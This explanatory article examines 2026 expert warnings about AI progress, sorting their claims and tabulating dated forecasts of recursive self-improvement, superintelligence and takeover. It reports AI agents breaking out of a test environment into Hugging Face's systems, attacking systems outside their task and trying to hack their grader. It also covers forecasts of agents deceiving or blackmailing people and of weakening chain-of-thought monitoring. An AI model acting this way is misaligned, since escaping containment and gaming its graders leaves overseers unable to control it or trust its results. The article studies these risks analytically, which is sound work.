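# Expert warnings about the pace of AI and robotics, and the evidence behind them

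## What expert warnings about AI claim

Expert warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements by researchers, company heads or departing employees that progress in the field brings a danger people should act on. They range from open letters with tens of thousands of signatures to essays and resignation posts. Many come from inside the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. In June 2024, current and former employees of such companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control over autonomous systems and human extinction.

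In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of competing laboratories signed a joint letter (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected his post with warnings from other laboratory staff. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year would matter greatly for the world it ends up in, according to Common Dreams's *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

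Wang's two sentences contain several claims. "Is arriving" is partly an observation and partly a forecast, and "the next year" gives a date for acting but not for the event itself. The claims have to be assessed separately, because evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

### The argument inside a warning

Most warnings contain some or all of five kinds of statement. In the right order they make an argument:

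1. Measurement of present progress: AI systems can now do certain work, and this ability is growing at a certain rate.
2. Dated prediction: at that rate, AI will reach a stated milestone by a stated time.
3. Claim about consequences: a system at that milestone will do serious harm unless certain safeguards are in place.
4. Claim of unpreparedness: those safeguards do not exist yet, and people need years to build them.
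5. Call to act: people should therefore start building the safeguards, or slow development down, now.

Anyone with the test results or the company's records can check a measurement today. A dated prediction can be checked once the date arrives, if it describes the event clearly. Claims about consequences are harder to check because nobody can observe a system that does not exist, so the people who make them argue from theory and from smaller incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Claims of unpreparedness depend on whether a working safeguard against a named hazard will be ready in time. The call to act can be judged as reasonable or unreasonable, rather than true or false. It is reasonable if the premises support it and the benefits of the action outweigh its drawbacks.

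This argument can hold even if the forecast date is wrong by several years. Suppose a safeguard takes five years to build, and a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 expects the dangerous system in 2029. If work on the safeguard starts then, it will finish at the end of 2031, which is too late. If the system instead arrives in 2033, the forecast was four years off, but the builders still had only a year or two to spare.

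The same point holds when nobody knows the date. Let *p* be the probability that the dangerous system arrives before the safeguard, *H* the harm it would then do, *r* the share of that harm which acting now would avert, and *c* the cost of acting. Acting now is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

The date affects the result only through *p*. With *H* = 100, *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, in any unit, the left side is 10 when *p* = 0.5. If the forecast was much too early and *p* is really 0.1, the left side is 2, which still exceeds *c* and justifies acting. If *H* is zero, the left side is zero whatever the date. An action that costs 5 units passes at *p* = 0.5 but fails at *p* = 0.1. Because a halt to development costs more than research into how a halt might work, a person who asks for the halt needs a better forecast than a person who asks for the research.

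A large enough *H* justifies almost any cost at almost any *p*, so the evidence for *H* matters a great deal, and experts disagree about it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete hazards, such as the use of AI models in operating nuclear plants, need rigorous evaluation (as summarised by Mediafax in *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, November 2026). In 2023 BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, circulated a letter whose signatories rejected the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", as Fortune (2023) reported. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers talk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If he is right, there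 may still be a case for acting, but in a different way. Some sceptics in the same debate fear that rules written to prevent a doomsday would favour the largest companies, which would worsen the danger LeCun describes.

People can also accept the call while disagreeing about its premises. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure does not show when the respondents expect anything to happen.

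### The milestones

A prediction needs an event, and most of the events in AI forecasts are versions of four milestones.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most intellectual work. "Skilled" and "most" are vague, and each survey sets its own threshold. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment but no longer does. If there is no such moment, two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether a prediction of AGI has come true.

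In its surveys, the research group AI Impacts uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system that drafts contracts and proves theorems but cannot lay bricks might count as AGI, but it would not be HLMI.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, but campaigners do not always use the word in the same sense. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The introduction to the petition it announces uses "essentially all cognitive tasks", a standard that AI could meet years later.

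Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. In Nolan's account, they take over meaningful parts of designing and training the next generation. The process comes in degrees. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that its models already wrote the large majority of the code its staff merged, which could be called an early form. In an extreme form, AI would set a company's research agenda and people would only watch. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating.

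### Median and conditional forecasts

Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years, and reports then quote the median. A single forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060 has a median of 2035, but also sees a 50% chance that it will take longer. If 2036 came without AGI, that would not prove the forecast wrong. A group's median is the middle answer. If five people say 2028, 2030, 2036, 2045 and 2080, the median is 2036, and it would still be 2036 if the last person had said 2300.

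A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can. By takeover he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. In September he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported both figures, which need not conflict. If both concerned the same event over the same period, and a slower pace removed the risk entirely, someone who saw a 30% chance of laboratories building at full speed would put the overall risk at 15% (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15).

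Conditional forecasts are hard to score. If the laboratories slow down, Christiano's 50 percent forecast will no longer apply, and nobody will learn whether he was right. This problem affects warnings more than other forecasts because the people who issue warnings hope to keep the condition from being met.

### A worked case: Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and journalists quickly took it up as a warning. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) begins with a night in 2023 when he and a colleague first saw that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer. The table sorts shortened versions of the sentences in the essay's first four paragraphs and its last one. In the table, "alignment" means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.

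| Pachocki's sentence, shortened | Kind | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| Results in mid-2023 gave OpenAI confidence that it could scale the training of reasoning models. | Measurement | A past result, from inside the company |
| That night he tried to take in that people will see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves "in our lifetime". | Dated prediction | A deadline decades away |
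| Three years later these models are a fast-growing part of the economy and are starting to push the boundaries of science. | Measurement | Checkable, though he gives no figures |
| They operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. | Measurement | Checkable |
| They are transforming computer security and bring clear new dangers. | Measurement and consequence | A danger he places in the present |
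| Much new research has happened, and researchers' understanding again differs a little from that of 2023. | Measurement | Too general to test |
| From internal results he strongly expects that this speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". | Prediction without a date | Outsiders cannot inspect the results |
| On the current path, systems of the next few years are likely to bring jumps as large or larger, and increasingly to drive their own development. | Dated prediction, conditional | "Few" sets no firm deadline, and the jumps have no unit |
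| The time calls for extreme caution. | Call to act | No action named |
| He is "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. | Unpreparedness | A worry, with the hazards left open |
| OpenAI will work on alignment, monitoring and defence and hold back scaling as needed, but broader interventions are required. | Call to act, with a pledge | OpenAI decides what "as needed" means |
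| No laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. | Unpreparedness | Specific about who lacks what |
| He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety bars exist. | Prediction without a date, and call to act | Hope and forecast in one sentence |
| International coordination needs to become a top priority for governments. | Call to act | Clear about whom he addresses |

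Pachocki describes the consequences mainly in the middle of his essay. He expects AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) to gain access to "any but the most secure infrastructure" and to affect much of the world even without a physical body. He says some will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. He also warns of engineered pathogens, and of power becoming concentrated once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. He qualifies his forecasts of progress with "could" or "likely", but several of his sentences about rogue agents use the plain future tense and give no probability or date.

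Pachocki offers two pieces of evidence for these warnings. The first is the Hugging Face incident, in which, by his account, the agents obeyed a ban on manipulating humans but took other actions outside their task. The second is that a method OpenAI relies on, reading a model's written chain of thought for signs of bad intent, is becoming less dependable. He reports that the company's evaluations show this decline, partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Both observations support the view that control is imperfect and may get worse. The prediction that agents will blackmail people in pursuit of their own ends is an extrapolation from this evidence, and he does not estimate how likely it is.

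Alongside the essay, OpenAI published measurements of its own research that are more modest than the forecast. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over.

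If recursive self-improvement takes until 2040, the forecast of "the next few years" will have been wrong, but most of Pachocki's proposals would still apply because he ties them to confidence in safety rather than to a date. He wants laboratories to scale only as far as that confidence justifies, and he wants mandatory safety bars enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. These proposals would lose their point if more capable systems reliably kept human values without much effort, however soon those systems arrived.

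Pachocki's essay also presents the strongest argument he sees against slowing down, which is that people will need much smarter AI to defend themselves against other AI. He partly accepts this argument but says it does not excuse recklessness. He also writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, so he is warning about work that he directs. Readers may trust him more because he sees results that outsiders do not, or less because his company gains if people believe its systems are this powerful.

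Within two days, other writers' accounts of Pachocki's essay had dropped much of its hedging. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026) quoted "No One Is Prepared" in its headline but left out the "I am concerned" that precedes those words in the essay. In *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who was openly restating the essay in his own voice, wrote that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement in a few years. Pachocki had written that progress "could" lead there, and had applied "the next few years" to systems that increasingly drive their own development. The paraphrase is a fair guess at his meaning, but it is a firmer prediction than the one he made.

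### The joint statements

Four joint statements since 2023 have drawn the most notice, and none of them contains a dated prediction of its own.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023 and signed by 31,810 people by the institute's count, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories claimed that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that nobody was planning for it with enough care. They raised the consequences mostly as questions, such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation, and did not forecast when anything would happen. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use.

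Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Meyer (2023) covered on 30 May. The statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It names a consequence and calls for action, but gives no measurement or date. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended it without making a forecast. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he argued that it was "not too early" to set up institutions, since pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19 either. Time noted that critics of the pause letter had already objected that apocalyptic talk distracts from the harm AI companies do in the present. Their objection concerned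 the choice of consequences and also did not address dates.

The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These conditions could take five years or fifty to meet. The introductory paragraph does mention "the coming decade", but only to describe when leading companies aim to build superintelligence. In the press release, Hardin goes further than the signed text, writing that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away.

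The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and that the world lacks the tools to pace it deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a likely catastrophe, complained that the wording plays down the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign who doubt that it is time to intervene.

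The list of signatories is better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what staff in general think. Andrew Trask calculated, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The letter gives no dates, but individual signatories discussed timing in their own comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, while his colleague Dean Ball does not know "whether or when" slowing AI down may be necessary.

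## The predictions now running and how precise they are

The joint statements give no dates, but individual researchers and company heads have offered several. In 2026, at least six well-known people in AI issued warnings about software and gave deadlines that fall after the end of that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so twice, in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in November, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He also gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the interview's central passages.

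TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reproduces much of Alexandr Wang's November post, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) does the same for Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Common Dreams reports Geoffrey Hinton's two claims. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026) gives the figures from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

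The table lists the claims by date. Where a speaker gave a span of months, the deadline counts from the day of the statement.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Stated probability | Condition | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | The loop in which AI helps to build AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from one generation building the next autonomously | January 2027 to January 2028 | None | None in that sentence | A laboratory's records, open to outsiders |
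| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor with no human involved | End of 2027; end of 2028 | About 30%; about 60% | None reported | The same records, and an agreed meaning of "no human involved" |
| Coxon, 9 September 2026 | The people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | End of 2029 or 2030 | None | None stated | For the belief, an anonymous survey of laboratory staff |
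| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | A swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | 12 March to 12 September 2027 | None | Agents more capable than July's and about as misaligned | A test on a closed network, or the takeover itself |
| Hinton, autumn 2026 | Congress has "maybe a year" left to act | About autumn 2027 | None | Congress does nothing | Hard to say, since a later law might still work |
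| Hinton, standing estimate | AI wipes out humanity | None | 10–20% | None reported | Only the event |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk" of an AI takeover | November 2029 | "Something like a coin flip" | The coin flip applies to the fastest possible development | A government tries to stop the systems and fails |
| Christiano, November 2026 | The same takeover, in the near term | November 2027 | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Well above 10% if developers do not slow down | The same |
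| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | November 2027 | About one in three | No slowdown | Contests against the best experts in most fields |
| Wang, 22 November 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving" | None for the event | None | None | A definition and a date |

### How the speakers arrive at their dates

Amodei's September claim starts from the break-in at Hugging Face. In his account, the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. He argues that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He says abilities are now growing faster because AI helps to build AI. He fears a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

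This would happen only if models became able to do it and developers had failed to train the misbehaviour out of them by then. Amodei gives no probability for either condition. If each has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the combined probability is 25%, and with damage of $300 billion the expected loss is $75 billion. If each has a 20% chance, the combined probability is 4% and the expected loss is $12 billion. Amodei introduces the claim with "it's my worry", which fits both estimates, but they justify quite different amounts of caution.

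Christiano defines his event more carefully. After an AI takeover, he says, even Donald Trump would be as helpless against the systems as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He expects this soon, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued in Toronto that AI's advances in mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would follow if machine learning research went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, though it also attracts more money and attention.

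He is wary of putting numbers on any of this. He told the audience that any figure is someone's subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or class of similar past events can supply one. He still gives several, and they are less precise than they look. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a judgement about orders of magnitude, so it covers anything from about 3% up, the midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale. His short-term window was "six to 12 months" in the first lecture and, as BetaKit reported, "six to 18 months" in the second.

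Some of Christiano's estimates can be checked against each other. If development does not slow, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a takeover risk significantly above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think there is a more than 30% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.33) that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within that same year. His September estimate of 15% over three years is about 5% a year if spread evenly. Assuming he means the same event, his estimate for the coming year has roughly doubled in two months.

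Christiano's forecast has moved further since 2023. Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview from that year, gives Christiano's "relatively modest timelines" as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In the November interview, Christiano called the speed of progress the most obvious thing he had got wrong.

Wang also argues from recent progress in mathematics. A few days before his post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang considers AI research much less intellectually demanding than that problem and concludes that AI will probably automate such research. In Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang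 compares the moment to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school competition. He thinks AI no longer lacks the intelligence to surpass people in every field, only the specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

This argument has two weak points. First, it was unclear when Wang wrote whether the proof was valid. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described the hypothesis as still unsolved. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had passed several important computer checks, and that independent mathematicians consulted by Scientific American thought it almost certainly valid. Second, even if the proof is sound, not all research can be checked by computer as a proof can. A new drug must be tested on patients,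 and a new training method requires a large, expensive experiment. If experimentation is one of the remaining gaps, closing it could take years, and Wang does not estimate how many.

Hinton's "maybe a year" is a deadline for legislators. If Congress passes nothing until 2028, that alone will not show whether the law came too late. The phrase has worked as a call to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence, replied to Wang's post that "it can't wait until 2027". Hinton also estimates a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but that estimate has no deadline, at least as Common Dreams reports it, so humanity's survival to any given date would not count against it.

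Coxon's best-known sentence is about what his colleagues believe. Evan Hubinger, an AI scientist who has worked at Anthropic, publicly supported it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that his own estimate is above 10% within the next decade. Two people's statements can't show how common this belief is among Coxon's colleagues, and "could" fits a belief in a 1% risk as well as a 50% one. Coxon also predicted that AI will "soon" be superhuman and able to "hack anything", but gave no year.

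Clark is the only one of the six to give two dates with a probability for each. His figures imply a 30% chance that the successor appears by the end of 2027 and, if it doesn't, a 43% chance (0.30 ÷ 0.70) that it appears during 2028, so he expects the risk to rise from one year to the next. Amodei had written something similar in January, in a passage that Lockwood excerpts, but used "may" instead of a number.

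Other forecasters who follow the field closely differ by several years. The research group AI Futures now also expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that outperforms all humans on the job around 2033. He added that he would expect the second within about a year of seeing the first, although his median dates for the two are further apart.

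His figures can be consistent. For example, the years in which AI research is automated and AI beats all humans on the job could be 2028 and 2033 in one possible future, 2030 and 2033 in a second, 2031 and 2032 in a third, 2033 and 2034 in a fourth, and 2040 and 2041 in a fifth. The medians are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the gap is only one year in three of the five futures. A government that subtracted one median from the other would overestimate how much warning it was likely to get.

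### How press reports change the claims

Press accounts have altered several of these claims, usually making them sound more certain. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, kept Amodei's "could" but wrote in his opening paragraph that a swarm might seize computers "within half a year", dropping the later half of the window. One version of the headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* read "we're 6–12 months away" from a swarm, though the version above the article uses "could be". In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized Amodei's essay as a warning that superhuman intelligence "will cause civilization-level damage" without smart and speedy intervention. Amodei opens that essay by rejecting "doomerism" and writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Wang found it "hard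 to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, but ETV Bharat changed this to "nearly impossible".

Changes to a deadline are easier to miss. Tom's Hardware restated Hubinger's estimate as a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", but he had written "within the next decade". If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years implies a little over 3% by the end of 2029, so the paraphrase roughly tripled the risk his estimate implied for the 2020s.

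The predicted event can also change when people repeat a prediction. Christiano said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in his lecture room. Twyman, *Why Humans Should Remain in the Loop*, restates this as a claim that most people will die from an AI-related event before the decade ends. Christiano gave no date, and the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. His remark would fit a person with a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 25% chance of dying from heart disease and smaller chances of dying from anything else.

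Hedged wording can also leave out how likely a prediction is. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, told listeners that one of Anthropic's co-founders, probably Clark, thinks AI "could" be improving itself without humans as soon as 2027. That sentence leaves out Clark's estimate of a 30% chance, which means he thought it probably wouldn't happen by then.

### A sharp claim and a vague one

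To be scored later, a forecast needs a deadline, a probability, any condition that applies, and an event that different judges would recognise. Clark's comes close, but "no human involved" is unclear. Somebody at the company will presumably approve the budget and rent the computers, and a judge would need to know whether that counts. A workable rule would let people set the goal and pay for the run, but not choose experiments, write code or fix failures from the start of the work until the model is finished. Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence about Clark's judgement, since he gave a 40% chance that it would not happen by the end of 2028.

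Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* specifies more carefully what it is predicting. Its author, Scott Alexander, defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecasts how long it will take from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, with an even chance that it takes less than ten years. Many warnings don't distinguish between the two events. Someone who hears that AI will soon be able to do a job, and then sees colleagues still doing it, may conclude that the forecast failed when AI can already do the job but hasn't yet taken it over.

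"Loss of control" is the least precise term in these predictions. In November Eli Lifland of AI Futures wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". Mowshowitz recounts that one reader asked what people mean by this and whether it might already have happened three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that some use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz lists several events the phrase could refer to, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. These events could be years apart, and some could happen without the others.

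Amodei's claim about the internet needs the most repair, because it is less precise than it looks. It gives a six-month window and names a botnet, but "could be capable" describes an ability, which can exist without anyone seeing it used. If September 2027 passes without a large botnet appearing, Amodei can say that such a swarm was possible and that good safeguards or luck prevented it. If one appears, critics can answer that it did not cover the entire internet. The claim also depends on agents misbehaving as they did in July, which is separate from what they are able to do.

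Splitting it in two deals with most of this. The figures below are only illustrations, and Amodei has endorsed none of them:

- By 12 September 2027, in a test on a closed network of 10,000 fully updated computers, AI agents working without human help will seize at least half of the machines and hold them for 30 days against a professional defence team. Probability: 30%.
- By the same date, outside evaluators will report that agents built on the same model attacked systems beyond their assigned task, without instructions to do so, in at least one test. Probability: 50%.

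Evaluators could run the first test without endangering anyone, and both statements could turn out false. But ten thousand computers are a tiny part of the internet, and a swarm that can hold them might still fail against the variety of equipment outside. Testing the wider claim would require several networks of increasing size and a rule for extrapolating from them. A written probability is still subjective, as Christiano would point out, but readers can compare such numbers with results over many forecasts. They cannot do that with "high risk", which by his account might mean 10%, 50% or 90% to different people.

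### What the speakers stand to gain

People who doubt these warnings often begin with the speakers' interests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) mentions critics who dismissed earlier warnings as hype. A warning that a company's product might take over the internet also implies that the product is very powerful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote, and Quartz wrote that his January essay also reads as "a positioning statement". A related suspicion is that a leading company spreads fear to slow down its competitors. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, calls this a familiar critique and rejects it, mainly because Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and concedes where he could be wrong.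 That is a judgement of his manner, and a skilled advocate would write in the same way. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself).

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than its tone. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with badges and laptops, whether or not its rivals do the same. This burdens the company and makes false claims easier to expose. But he also asks for pacing and says explicitly that this does not mean halting model training.

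In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek says that AI companies "need to walk the talk" and that he does not expect them to stop developing models. The statistician Will Fithian similarly complained that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. The next day Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wants all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of recursive self-improvement. That policy would reduce the danger Wang describes, and it would also suit Meta, which serves billions of users.

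Yann LeCun argues that central control of AI is the greater danger, because frightened governments will restrict who may build advanced AI and so leave the technology with a few companies and states. His argument does not depend on whether the people warning about AI are sincere. He could cite Amodei's plan, which asks the US government to consider antitrust waivers so that American AI companies can coordinate, including by limiting the rate of progress. In most industries, regulators would treat an agreement among the leading firms to limit development as a cartel.

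But the second step depends on how governments write the rules. A limit on only the largest training runs would restrict Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but not a university laboratory. A licence that every developer had to buy would favour those companies instead. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest against particular remedies. It is not evidence that the danger is small, and he relies on other arguments for that.

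Coxon wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt". He says many executives and senior researchers soften their language in public to sound sensible but express fear in private. If so, the published warnings understate what insiders believe. In the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish translation, he also explains why people who fear AI keep building it. He says many people at OpenAI have never really taken in the risks, while those at Anthropic understand the risks but want to get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in the same week, similarly described researchers who want to do right and feel that their companies are trapped in a race.

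Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any stock, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Other researchers who quit over safety had usually worked for years and already owned their shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The same article says he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still has a financial stake in the industry. He also gained an audience, with more than 115 million views of his post. Still, somebody who wanted only to raise Anthropic's value would have waited two more months to own his shares.

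His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but how much it should change anyone's view of the danger depends on how often people like him are right. Suppose a reader gives a warning a 20% chance of being true if the speaker is sincere and 10% if not. If the reader thinks the speaker is as likely to be sincere as not, the warning has a 15% chance of being true overall. If the resignation raises the probability of sincerity to 95%, that chance rises to 19.5%, and certainty would raise it only to 20%. To go higher, the reader would need some reason to think that sincere researchers judge such questions well.

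Coxon trained models at two leading laboratories for three years, so he is well placed to report that progress is not slowing and that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested. He told Axios, Mint's source, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to win would do later, and working at a laboratory gives an employee no special knowledge of that.

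Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei within about a day. Their agreement adds less than it might seem to, because the four run competing businesses with similar incentives and draw on much the same kinds of internal results. A mistake or bias in one could easily be present in all. Christiano has no AI product to sell, though he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he says he speaks only for himself. He told Patel that much of his recent change of mind came from measurements of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, helped make those measurements.

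## The evidence that AI progress is accelerating

Deadlines as short as Clark's or Amodei's usually depend on one of two arguments. The first is that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown at a steady enough rate for a forecaster to calculate when it will reach a given level. The second is that if AI now does part of the work of building AI, progress should speed up, and dates calculated from past data will be too late.

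### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator that helped to measure the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon might spend five minutes on a two-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

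To estimate a horizon, METR has human experts do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

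where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

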